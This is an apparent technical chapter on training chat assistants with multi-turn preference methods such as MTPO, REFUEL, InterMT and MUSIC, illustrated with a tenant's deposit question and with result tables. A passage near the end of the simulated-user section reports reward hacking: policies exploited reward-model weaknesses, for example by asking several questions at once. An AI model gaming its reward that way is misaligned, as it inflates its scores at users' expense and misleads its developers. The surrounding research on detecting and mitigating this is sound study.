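Developers can generate the part of a conversation that nobody wrote. In the deposit example, they can let the assistant give its general advice and continue the conversation to the end. They can then return to the user's opening question, have the assistant ask where the user lives, and finish that conversation too. The two endings show what each first reply led to. This is easy with text because a language model can restart a conversation from any point, given the transcript up to there.

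The original user is rarely available for a second run, so another language model usually plays the user. Two methods from 2024 train assistants on conversations completed this way. MTPO compares finished conversations that may share only their opening message, while REFUEL returns to a point partway through a conversation and finishes it twice from there.

### A reply's value against other conversations

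*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), which is built on choices between finished conversations. P(τ ≻ τ′) is the probability that a rater prefers finished conversation τ to τ′ when both began with the same opening. MTPO doesn't assume that this probability comes from Bradley-Terry scores, so preferences can form a cycle, as they could with three OpenAssistant replies. There may then be no best policy in the ordinary sense, so MTPO looks for a policy whose conversations are preferred at least half the time to those of any other policy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

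To train individual replies, the method needs a value for each one. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, the value of reply y after history s is

Q(s, y) = E[P(τ ≻ τ′)]

Here τ passes through s and continues with y, and the current policy generates the rest. The same policy generates the other conversation, τ′, from the opening message, so τ′ may never pass through s.

In the earlier example, the policy gave A and B equally often. After A, 80% of conversations ended at 1.0 and 20% at 2.0. After B, 90% ended at 2.0 and 10% at 0. Overall, then, 55% of the policy's conversations end at 2.0, 40% at 1.0 and 5% at 0. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a conversation that ends at 1.0 beats a randomly drawn one 38% of the time, and one that ends at 2.0 does so 61% of the time. Averaging over the possible endings gives

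Q(A) = 0.43 and Q(B) = 0.57

Reply A1 beats its sibling A2 69% of the time, but the conversation it completes wins only 38% of the time against the policy's conversations in general. This low win rate reduces the value of A, so a problem at the second turn affects training at the first.

The policy then changes according to

π_new(y | s) ∝ μ(y | s)^(αη) · π_old(y | s)^(1 − αη) · exp(η Q(s, y))

where μ is the reference policy, η sets the size of the step and α sets the strength of the penalty. In words, each reply keeps most of its old probability, moves a little towards the reference policy, and gains probability if its value is high. With η at 1 and no penalty, the probability of B rises from 50% to 53.5%. The policy then holds new conversations and the process repeats.

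Shani and colleagues proved that these updates converge to the equilibrium when the algorithm can store and compute every value exactly. That isn't possible for language, so their working version samples two conversations from each opening, has a trained preference model compare them, and uses a second network to estimate values partway through each conversation.

### A simulated teacher and student

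For their main experiment, Shani and colleagues created Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or Machu Picchu to a student. Each student prefers to learn in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities, and may become anxious, rude or bored otherwise. The teacher doesn't know this preference at the start, just as the assistant doesn't know where the tenant lives.

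Google's Gemini Ultra wrote sample lessons from these descriptions. Shani and colleagues used the lessons to fine-tune two smaller T5 models, one as teacher and one as student. They also had Gemini choose one lesson from each pair, with instructions to favour clear, enthusiastic teaching that encouraged questions. MTPO and multi-turn RLHF both use these choices for training, but multi-turn RLHF first fits a Bradley-Terry reward model for finished conversations to them. A variant called MTPO-τ generates more varied practice lessons by mixing the current policy with the reference policy.

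Two baselines instead learned from choices between sibling replies. In one, Gemini read the lesson so far and two possible teacher replies, then immediately chose one. In the other, the models continued the lesson from each reply, and Gemini compared the finished lessons.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first-named method won. Gemini Ultra judged the comparisons in the first two columns, which are for teachers with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Flan-T5, a smaller model, judged those in the last column.

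| Comparison | Gemini, 770M | Gemini, 3B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against judging at once | 55% | 82% | 60% |
| MTPO-τ against judging at once | 72% | 95% | 65% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against judging after completion | | | 59% |
| MTPO-τ against judging after completion | | | 63% |
| Judging after completion against judging at once | | | 48.5% |

Multi-turn RLHF had a much smaller advantage with the 770M teacher than with the 3B teacher. The 59% and 82% figures came from different judges, so comparing them doesn't show that completing the lessons closed most of the gap. In Flan-T5's evaluations, multi-turn RLHF beat the two baselines by almost the same margin, and its results varied by five or six points between training runs.

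Surprisingly, the last row shows that letting Gemini see how both lessons turned out produced a teacher no better than asking it to choose immediately. This should have helped if the main problem with choosing immediately is that the judge can't see the consequences.

The prompt probably explains part of it. Gemini's instructions for judging immediately were to assume that the lesson continued and to say which reply would lead to the better interaction. Gemini had written the original lessons, so it was in a good position to make that forecast. A single completed lesson is also noisy evidence of a reply's quality. In the deposit example, a conversation through B ends worse than one through A in 10% of pairs, only because the user left, and the two tie in another 18%.

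A second experiment, in which a simulated car dealer tries to get a high price, tested whether working without a reward hurts performance. Apparently it doesn't. MTPO trained from preference data scored an average of 58.6, against 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF, even though Shani and colleagues had generated the preferences from sale prices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Stored histories and live ones

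MTPO trains on conversations generated by the policy in training, whereas last-reply training takes its histories from a dataset. With last-reply training, the policy learns to continue conversations in which another model or a volunteer wrote the earlier replies. But when people use the policy as an assistant, the earlier replies are its own. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift and designed REFUEL to remove it.

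Suppose the assistant asked for the country first in most stored conversations about deposits. A policy trained on the later turns learns to explain the Scottish scheme when the history contains "Scotland". If that policy opens with general advice when it generates the first reply itself, it soon has to answer a complaint about a cleaning charge with no country in the history. It has had little training on such histories, particularly in identifying its own first reply as the cause of the problem.

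Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, worked out how far such differences could add up. Let J be a policy's average total reward over a conversation of H turns, R_max the largest possible reward at one turn, and ε_i the average difference between the new and old policies' reply probabilities at turn i, counting turns from zero and measuring on stored histories. Then

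|J(new) − J(old)| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) ε_i

A difference at an early turn counts more because it can alter the history at every later turn. If ε is the same at each of the H turns, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, which is 10ε for four turns and 36ε for eight. The limit grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

This is a worst case, and real conversations often recover. A user can bring the assistant back to the point by repeating a question. The bound also covers changes in either direction, including the improvements that training is meant to produce. It shows that stored histories give no firm guarantee over long conversations, but it doesn't show that performance will fall.

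### REFUEL, step by step

REFUEL stands for "regressing the relative future". One round goes as follows.

1. The current policy holds a conversation with a simulated user, and the algorithm picks one of its turns at random.
2. The conversation up to that turn becomes the history s, and the policy writes two replies to it, y and y′.
3. The policy and the simulated user finish the conversation after each reply.
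4. A reward model scores the two finished conversations. Call the scores G and G′.
5. After collecting many such pairs, developers train the policy to make the expression below as small as possible on average.

[ (1/η) · ( ln[π_new(y | s) / π_old(y | s)] − ln[π_new(y′ | s) / π_old(y′ | s)] ) − (G − G′) ]²

The first part measures how much more the new policy has raised the probability of y than that of y′. Training makes this match the difference between the two final scores, so y gains probability relative to y′ if the conversation after y ended better.

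The formula is derived the same way as DPO's, with the reply's long-run value, now written Q(s, y), in place of the reward. The term that depends only on the history again cancels between siblings, so REFUEL doesn't need a second network to estimate values, which saves a lot of memory.

Nobody knows Q, but the difference between two final scores can stand in for it. G is one draw from the possible final scores after y, whose average is Q(s, y), and G′ is one draw from those after y′. Averages subtract, so

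E[G − G′] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

Take reply A as y and reply B as y′. Their long-run values in the example were 1.2 and 1.8. The final scores of a single pair can differ in four ways:

| After A | After B | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 72% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | 8% |
| 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 | 2% |

No pair shows the true gap of −0.6, which is the average of the four rows. Squared error is smallest when a prediction equals the average, so with enough pairs the regression learns −0.6 as chance differences between users cancel out. In effect, REFUEL estimates the gap that a rater with perfect foresight would have known. If the old policy gave A and B equally often and η is 1, the new policy gives B 65% of the time.

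"Unbiased" here means unbiased for a particular simulated user, reward model and policy. The reward model matters because G − G′ compares two conversations with different later histories, and choices between siblings don't determine how the scores of those histories should differ. If a reward model had learned to add an extra 3 points to every history that passes through A, the average difference would be +2.4, and REFUEL would learn to give the general advice. Gao and colleagues took existing reward models as given. Their method relies on the reward model to compare branches, so it works only as well as that model scores whole conversations.

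They also proved that, if the regression errors stay small, REFUEL eventually does about as well as any policy whose histories and replies the training conversations cover. This coverage matters because, if the current policy never asks where the user lives, no pair will contain that question, and training can't teach the policy that asking helps.

Finishing every conversation takes a lot of compute. *CollabLLM* (2025) also samples the conversation forward with a simulated user, but reduces the compute by sampling only a limited number of turns. A few turns would be enough to show that the advice about small claims was wrong. They could miss the problem with promising to withhold quiz answers if the user doesn't ask for one until after five questions.

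### REFUEL's results by turn

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user. For 500 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B, at every length from one to five turns.

The main baselines were DPO and REBEL, an earlier method that uses the same kind of regression on single replies. Each had several versions, which differed in whether they used stored histories or ones generated by the current policy, and whether they scored the conversation immediately after the two replies or finished both conversations first. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the untrained model.

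| Method | Histories | Scored | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | stored | at once | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | stored | after completion | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO | live | at once | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | stored | at once | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
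| REBEL | stored | after completion | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | live | at once | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | live | after completion | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The clearest pattern is how the results change as conversations get longer. REBEL with stored histories and immediate scoring has the highest first-turn result in the table but falls below 50% by the fourth turn, while REFUEL starts lower and improves. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the ten-point gap between these two methods at the fifth turn is unlikely to be.

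Gao and colleagues also looked at the conversations and found that the other methods tended to redo a whole calculation at each turn, while REFUEL's model built on what it had already worked out. REFUEL's model scored a few points above the untrained 70B model at the fourth and fifth turns, although the 70B model had been far ahead at the first.

A second setup used recorded user messages from HH-RLHF and UltraInteract in their original order, regardless of what the assistant had said. On HH-RLHF, REFUEL beat the untrained model in 82.8% of comparisons. REBEL did so in 80.2% with live histories and 78.6% when it completed conversations from stored ones. This setup tests whether a policy can handle its own earlier replies, but not whether it asks good questions, since the user in the deposit conversation would type "Scotland" even if the assistant hadn't asked.

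### Is the shared history to blame?

Shani and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the turn-level baselines lost. First, the turn-level reward models were inaccurate because a single reply's effect on the whole conversation is hard to capture. Second, values estimated for one policy become wrong as training changes that policy. Third, choices between sibling replies consider only decisions on one path and don't compare that path with others. The third reason seems to conflict with REFUEL, which works well even though every pair it uses shares a history.

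The conflict mostly disappears once we separate the point where two conversations part from the point where someone judges them. Both papers use a standard result about long-run value, which for two policies π and π′ (ignoring penalties) is

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ E[Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)]

The sum runs over the turns of conversations held by π′, while Q and V are the long-run values under π. Each term compares a reply with the average reply to the same history. A policy can therefore improve over the whole conversation using only differences between sibling replies, provided these are differences in long-run value. MTPO's update also depends only on such differences, since adding the same amount to Q for every reply to a history leaves the new probabilities unchanged. MTPO makes the wider comparison when it judges finished conversations, and REFUEL makes it through the reward model.

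The experimental results are less clear than the theory, but they come closest to isolating the effect of judging after a single reply. In REBEL's two versions with stored histories, completing both conversations before comparing them raised the average by 2.7 points. With live histories, moving from REBEL's immediate scoring to REFUEL raised it by about 2. These gains are modest, but about 46% of REFUEL's pairs had nothing left to complete, because the algorithm draws a length between one and five turns and then a turn within that length, which is often the last. Shani and colleagues found no gain from completing both lessons, but their judge had been asked to look ahead whether or not the lessons were completed.

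Outdated data could mean two things, one of which is outdated histories. Moving REBEL from stored to live histories while keeping immediate scoring raised its average by 2.7 points. However, 54% of the stored conversations had only one turn, compared with 20% of the live ones, so the models with live histories were also trained more on long conversations. Live histories also didn't always give better results. RLOO, a third method in the study, averaged 50.2 when conversations were completed from stored histories and 48.0 with immediate scoring on live ones.

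The other kind is outdated labels, which describe what would happen if an earlier policy carried on. Neither study isolates their effect, but REFUEL's two rounds hint that it may be small. All the pairs in the first round came from the untrained model, and the second round replaced them with fresh ones, yet the average rose only from 56.3 to 56.6. Old labels could matter more over a longer training run, because the policy would move further from its starting point.

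No experiment isolates the effect of a shared history. When Shani and colleagues compared multi-turn RLHF with the baseline that judged conversations after completion, the two methods differed both in whether the compared conversations shared a history and in whether value estimates were updated as the policy changed. A clean test would complete conversations under the current policy in both arms, use the same judge, and change only the point where the two conversations in each pair diverge. REFUEL's success makes it unlikely that a shared history is a serious handicap by itself.

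### When a model plays the user

Models also supplied every preference in these two studies. Shani and colleagues say they aimed to match Gemini's preferences rather than a human rater's, and GPT-4 judged REFUEL. *InterMT* got better results from human raters' turn-level judgements, so human raters may not favour whole-conversation training to the same degree.

The simulated users are a bigger worry. Gao and colleagues instructed Llama to play the user and write the next question. This simulated user never abandons the conversation, and it is not well suited to answering clarifying questions. If the assistant asks where the flat is, a real tenant would type "Scotland", but the simulated user has been told to ask another question. It also has to invent the flat, the landlord and the country. REFUEL's results are therefore good evidence about follow-up questions on reasoning tasks, but weaker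 evidence about whether an assistant learns to ask for information it lacks.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulator used to train an assistant affects real users. They trained copies of the same small assistant on whole conversations, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model told to play a user. Another used the same underlying model but was trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people tried the resulting assistants on writing tasks.

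The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, so the training had made no detectable difference. Its training scores didn't reveal this, because its average score with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the simulator built from real messages won 58%. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help significantly, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did.

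Their study used a role-player that also invented the opening request, whereas Gao and colleagues took openings from a dataset. In an automated test, real openings helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. In the human comparisons, as in those behind Anthropic's win rates between models, both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so the results might underrate an assistant that planned ahead well.

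Live conversations with a poor simulator can be worse than stored histories. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks. On conversational maths problems, its accuracy was 85.0% with stored histories and 89.3% with live conversations. On document editing, live conversations lowered its score from 33.8 to 26.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. Wang and colleagues blame simulated users who accept bad edits and give away answers. After they trained the simulator on example conversations, maths accuracy rose to 91.5% and the editing score to 34.6, which was within the usual variation of the stored-history result. They describe the improved simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but its examples came from a larger model playing the user.

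Their analysis gives the same kind of bound for errors in the simulator as for changes in the policy. A small difference between the simulated and the real user can affect every later turn, and the result depends more on the simulated user as the continuation gets longer. Finishing both branches therefore isn't automatically safer than judging early.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users with varied profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. A simulator's weaknesses matter less in evaluation than in training, because a fixed assistant doesn't adapt to them. Researchers have nevertheless continued to train assistants on complete simulated conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains a user simulator, freezes it, and then has the assistant hold groups of complete conversations with it for each task.

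A better simulator wouldn't fix a reward model that gives high scores too easily. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that policies trained over several turns exploited some of the same weaknesses as policies trained on single replies. For example, they put several questions in one message. An assistant trained this way might well ask the tenant which country they live in, but it could also ask for the lease date, the deposit amount and the landlord's reasons, whether or not it needed them.

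## Datasets and reward models that compare whole conversations

MTPO and REFUEL both need a way to judge finished conversations, and both used existing models. Human comparisons of whole conversations are scarce. HH-RLHF follows a single path through each conversation. OpenAssistant stores threads that branch at the first reply, but its volunteers never ranked those threads against each other. Later projects get this data by paying people to compare whole conversations or by having a model write pairs in which one conversation is deliberately worse.

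### Trees of text and images

*InterMT* used paid workers, and its conversations mix text and images. For example, a user might upload a cake design, ask for improvements and then request an image of the result. The developers, mainly at Peking University, started with about 100,000 examples from public datasets, web pages and their own writing. They used GPT-4o to help select and rewrite the ones likely to need a follow-up, which left 15,604 opening questions.

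Models then wrote both sides of each conversation. At each turn, models playing the user proposed ten follow-up messages, which the developers filtered to one to three that weren't too alike. Other models wrote at least ten replies to each, with images from generators, editing tools and web searches, and the developers filtered these to two to four. Keeping two user messages and three replies at every turn would multiply the number of conversations by six each time, so the developers had to prune heavily. The final set had 52,600 conversations, 42% of them with five or more turns.

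A reply in such a tree can have several user follow-ups, whereas OpenAssistant's published settings allow only one. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a reply from chance variation in the user's next message. The simulated user could also object, react emotionally or end the conversation, while REFUEL's was instructed to ask another question. However, it was still a model and had no real need for the help it requested.

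Thirty full-time workers labelled the data. They first scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities: the match between text and images, the look of the images, coherence with earlier turns, and the writing. They also chose the better of two turns. Then they scored whole conversations on five qualities: awareness of context, helpfulness and completeness, getting the crucial steps right, the match between text and images throughout, and consistent style. They also chose the better conversation. The dataset has 32,459 preference annotations, covering both single turns and whole conversations. According to the conference version of *InterMT*, outside experts and the developers rechecked 5–10% of the data.

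Only the second list includes helpfulness. In the deposit example, a turn that gives clear, coherent general advice could get full marks, and its failure to help the tenant would count only when raters scored the whole conversation. So when turn and conversation labels disagree, the cause could be the different criteria rather than the fact that raters are judging the whole conversation.

### Pairs that share a prefix and pairs that share a question

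*InterMT* trains reward models with two objectives, both based on the Bradley-Terry formula. *Prefix preference* compares two replies to the same history, with the usual loss for siblings. *Chain-based preference* compares two whole conversations, τ_w and τ_l, that start from the same opening question x₁ but have different first replies:

loss = −ln σ(r(x₁, τ_w) − r(x₁, τ_l))

In the nine-message deposit tree, the first objective covers A against B, A1 against A2, and B1 against B2. The second covers the four pairs that OpenAssistant's volunteers never ranked, such as A1 against B1. Once those pairs are in the data, a reward model that adds 3 points to every history passing through A will predict the wrong choices.

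*InterMT* trained judges on top of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and tested them on conversations with new opening questions. The turn-level objective worked better. The released judge agrees with people 75% of the time, and the download page describes it as a judge of individual turns.

However, judges trained on whole conversations carried over to turns more easily than judges trained on turns carried over to whole conversations. The developers suggest that overall preferences are more stable, while turn-level ones depend on the immediate context. Turn pairs may also be easier to predict, which would fit both this result and the previous one. Two conversations differ in more places than two replies to the same history, so any judge might look better on turns.

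General-purpose models were poor substitutes for the raters. When five of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged pairs from the dataset, they matched the human choice 50–54% of the time for turns and 51–55% for whole conversations. Guessing would give 50%. Current models are much stronger and might do better, but the next method depends on a model older than most of the five tested here.

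### Conversations that are worse by design

*MUSIC*, a method from Li and colleagues, addresses the shortage of pairs that differ before the final turn. A reward model trained on the usual pairs may take many turns as input, but it learns to judge only the last one. Its training data contains no pairs in which one conversation gradually goes wrong.

The method manufactures such pairs as follows:

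1. Take a stored conversation of H turns, where a turn is a user message and its reply. Pick a number h between 1 and H, each equally likely, and keep the first h turns.
2. Copy this opening into two branches.
3. In each branch, have Gemini 1.5 Pro play the user and write the next message.
4. In the better branch, have the same model answer as the assistant. In the worse branch, tell it to invent a request that is close to the user's but different, and to answer that one well.
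5. Add the answer to the transcript, leave out the invented request, and repeat from step 3 for up to five turns.

Suppose the tenant asks how to apply to the dispute service. In the worse branch, the model might instead explain how landlords register with it. The reply would be fluent and accurate but wouldn't help the tenant, and the next reply would fail to answer the tenant in some other way.

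Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from Skywork, an existing preference collection. They trained the *MUSIC* reward model on the combined data and another reward model on Skywork alone. With each reward model, they had a small assistant write 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies at each of three turns, and continued the conversation from the candidate the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and judged the finished conversations, with each pair shown in both orders. It preferred the conversations guided by the *MUSIC* reward model on prompts from both HH-RLHF and UltraInteract, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates.

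The extra pairs didn't harm performance on RewardBench, a test made up mainly of single-turn comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork and *MUSIC* | 87.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |

The gain in reasoning surprised Li and colleagues, who suspect that coherent long dialogues teach a reward model something about following steps. The new pairs could also be useful for reasons unrelated to their length. Both reward models trained for the same number of steps, so extra training time doesn't explain the gain. But Li and colleagues didn't train a third model with 31,000 extra pairs in which only the last reply missed the point, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from spreading the difference over several turns.

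The multi-turn test is also limited because the reward model only compares replies to the same history at each turn, so any amount it adds to the score for that history cancels out. A win shows that the model picks replies that lead to conversations Gemini judges better, but not that it can tell which of two finished conversations with different histories went better.

The pairs also never compare different first replies, because the shared opening always contains at least one full turn. So the method would not contrast a first reply that gives general advice with one that asks where the tenant lives.

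### A preference that nobody expressed

*MUSIC* labels each pair according to how it was constructed, without a person or model comparing the two conversations. That seems fairly safe for this contrast, because hardly anyone would prefer an assistant that keeps answering a similar question instead of the one asked, although an invented request might sometimes suit the user better than the real one.

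Such pairs are therefore good for teaching a reward model to notice a fault that people agree on, but they help little when people disagree. A tenant in a hurry may want advice straight away, while another may prefer to answer a question first, and both conversations would be on topic. The method also doesn't capture how strong a preference is. If 73% of raters would prefer the conversation that ends in B1, a useful score should reflect the other 27%, but in the manufactured data the better branch is always marked as preferred.

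Gemini wrote the pairs, simulated the user and picked the winner, so a reward model could do well on the test by learning Gemini's preferences. This makes the test weaker evidence about people's preferences. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest checking the method against human judgements.

A judge's errors may also change as a conversation goes on. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with some emotional content, compared an AI judge's scores with those of five people on a five-point scale. The judge scored empathy higher than the people did, by 0.18 points in early turns and 0.50 in late ones. This was a pilot with 59 scored turns. The people could see the judge's scores, which probably pulled their own scores closer to the judge's, so the real gap may be larger.

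### The price of a single verdict

Whole-conversation comparisons are still useful because they can expose differences that emerge only over several turns, as *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, although no way of asking for a judgment is reliable in every case.

Comparing whole conversations takes more reading per choice. A rater comparing two four-turn conversations with the same opening message reads 15 different messages to make one choice, while an HH-RLHF worker reads eight replies over four turns and makes four choices.

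A single verdict on a conversation also hides how much preferences vary between turns. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a human's reply and a model's at each of 23 turns. Most preferred the human's reply at 20 of them, but the share preferring the model's ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, with no significant trend across turns. An overall verdict for the human would fairly summarize the dialogue, even though most participants preferred the model's reply at turn 19.

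To see how quickly the information thins out, suppose each reply makes an independent contribution to a conversation's quality. Suppose too that the contributions follow the same normal distribution and raters always pick the better conversation. For two conversations of T turns, the probability that the winner also made the better contribution at any particular turn is

1/2 + arcsin(1/√T)/π

With one turn this is 100%. With four it is 67%, and with 18 it is 58%, not much better than a coin toss.

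Training on such a label can change a reply's probability in the wrong direction. A conversation's log-probability is the sum of its replies' log-probabilities, so when DPO makes a conversation more or less likely, it gives every reply in it the same push. Suppose the deposit conversation through B1 beats the one through A1. DPO then makes A less likely, as it should, but it also makes A1 less likely after A, even though A1 is the better of the two answers to A. Training on other pairs, such as A1 against A2, would eventually correct this, but that takes more data.

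Written explanations can help to find the turn at fault. *InterMT*'s workers gave reasons for their scores, criticised replies and suggested improvements. Agreement between raters rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on the three qualities with before-and-after figures. The general-purpose models that did poorly at choosing between pairs were much better at explaining which steps were crucial and whether the assistant had done what the user wanted. GPT-4o scored them at up to 4.38 out of 5, and people checked its judgements. The best models went through the conversation turn by turn before drawing a conclusion.

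### From whole interviews to single questions

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues ran into these problems in *Note2Chat* (2026) while training a model to interview patients. They used GPT-4o to turn hospital notes on 4,972 patients into doctor-patient conversations averaging 17.8 turns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these conversations to play the doctor, then had it practise with a larger model playing the patient.

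For preference training, the doctor model interviewed each patient 15 times. A formula scored each interview:

score = recall + (recall / highest recall) · (1 − rank/5) − αT/2

Recall is the share of relevant findings in the hospital note that the interview uncovered. Rank is the position of the right diagnosis in the doctor's list of five, T is the number of turns, and α sets the penalty for length. An interview scored zero if the doctor's list missed the right diagnosis. Pairing high-scoring interviews with low-scoring ones gave 11,403 pairs of whole conversations without human raters.

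Zhou and colleagues list three drawbacks of training on these pairs. Early mistakes can send a long interview off track, one signal for the whole interview doesn't identify the weak questions, and the model may not learn when to stop. They therefore treat the interview as a series of separate decisions. Before each message, the doctor model writes a private summary of the information it has and a plan for the next step. A question scores 1 point if it uncovers a new relevant finding and 0 if it doesn't. A diagnosis scores higher if it is right and is based on more of the findings. They scored ten candidate messages at each turn, which produced 95,811 pairs.

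These pairs compare siblings, but the score for a question depends on the patient's answer, which comes one turn later. By the same rule, "Where do you live?" would get its point once the tenant answered "Scotland".

The table shows both versions before and after preference training, on 500 test patients. Precision is the number of relevant findings uncovered divided by the number of turns.

| Version | Stage | Recall | Precision | Right diagnosis listed first | Turns |
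|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interviews | before | 39.2% | 50.1% | 62.8% | 15.8 |
| Whole interviews | after | 55.4% | 41.8% | 62.0% | 27.5 |
| Single turns | before | 44.8% | 45.8% | 60.8% | 20.5 |
| Single turns | after | 46.2% | 54.5% | 70.0% | 17.3 |

Training on whole interviews made the doctor more thorough and much more long-winded but did not improve diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy rose by nine points with training on single turns, and the interviews got shorter. For comparison, GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first 49% of the time.

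The private notes probably don't explain the difference by themselves, because the version that had them was slightly worse at diagnosis before preference training. The difference could also arise because the single-turn version had over eight times as many pairs and its scores came from a different formula. The longer interviews seem to result from the first formula in particular. It was meant to penalise length, but the reward for uncovering more findings evidently outweighed the penalty. A larger α might have fixed that without changing the unit of comparison.

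Medical interviews also suit turn-by-turn scoring unusually well because the hospital note provides a list of facts to uncover, which most conversations lack. Software can use the list to check each question immediately. But even in a medical interview, this scoring would give no credit for a reassuring remark that leads a patient to mention something embarrassing three turns later.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *CM2*, a study of assistants that use software tools. They had a model judge each turn against a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the assistant proposed a cheaper van when the first one exceeded the budget. They then compared giving credit to single steps, to turns, or to the whole conversation. With finer credit, the assistant improved faster at first, but training later collapsed, and the finer the credit, the earlier and more severe the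 collapse. With one total for the whole conversation, the assistant learned more slowly but continued to improve.

They blame noise. A judge's mistake about one step directly affects training, whereas a total over many checks averages mistakes out. They expect step-level credit to become workable with more reliable judges. If they're right, the two papers are compatible. Checking whether a question uncovered a finding in the hospital note is easier than checking whether a step satisfied a checklist, which would explain why finer labels helped in the first case and hurt in the second. Human choices between sibling replies are closer to the harder case, given how often raters disagree. The checklists also show that detailed judgements of single turns can be combined into one score for the whole conversation.

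### Do the two kinds of judgement agree?

It would help to know how often people's turn-by-turn choices between replies favour the conversation they would choose as a whole. No human study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have labelled the same conversations both ways and reported that figure, though one may exist.

*InterMT* comes closest, with labels for both single turns and whole conversations, and it reports correlations between its nine qualities. It also reports that replies could score well one at a time while the conversation drifted in style and left out key steps. But the same workers scored the turns first and based their scores for the whole conversation on them, so any agreement between the two levels would partly reflect the procedure. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) is accompanied by Daily-MTD, a set of 600 everyday dialogues.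 Its human ratings and preferences, and its more detailed judgements on ten qualities, apply to whole dialogues rather than separate turns.

*InterMT* provides better evidence on whether raters agree with one another at each level. Agreement averaged 85% over the four turn-level qualities and 82% over the five conversation-level ones. The workers agreed only slightly less when judging whole conversations, although scoring every turn first must have helped.

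A proper study would give the two tasks to different people, and its result would need a baseline. In the deposit example, 62% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and 73% prefer the conversation ending in B1 to the one ending in A1. Take one rater from each task. They favour the same branch with probability

0.62 × 0.27 + 0.38 × 0.73 = 0.44

Two raters who both read the whole conversations would agree only 61% of the time, since 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. Judging early therefore lowers agreement by 17 points in this case, from 61% to 44%. A study that reported only the 44% would make the effect look much worse, suggesting near-total confusion between the two tasks.
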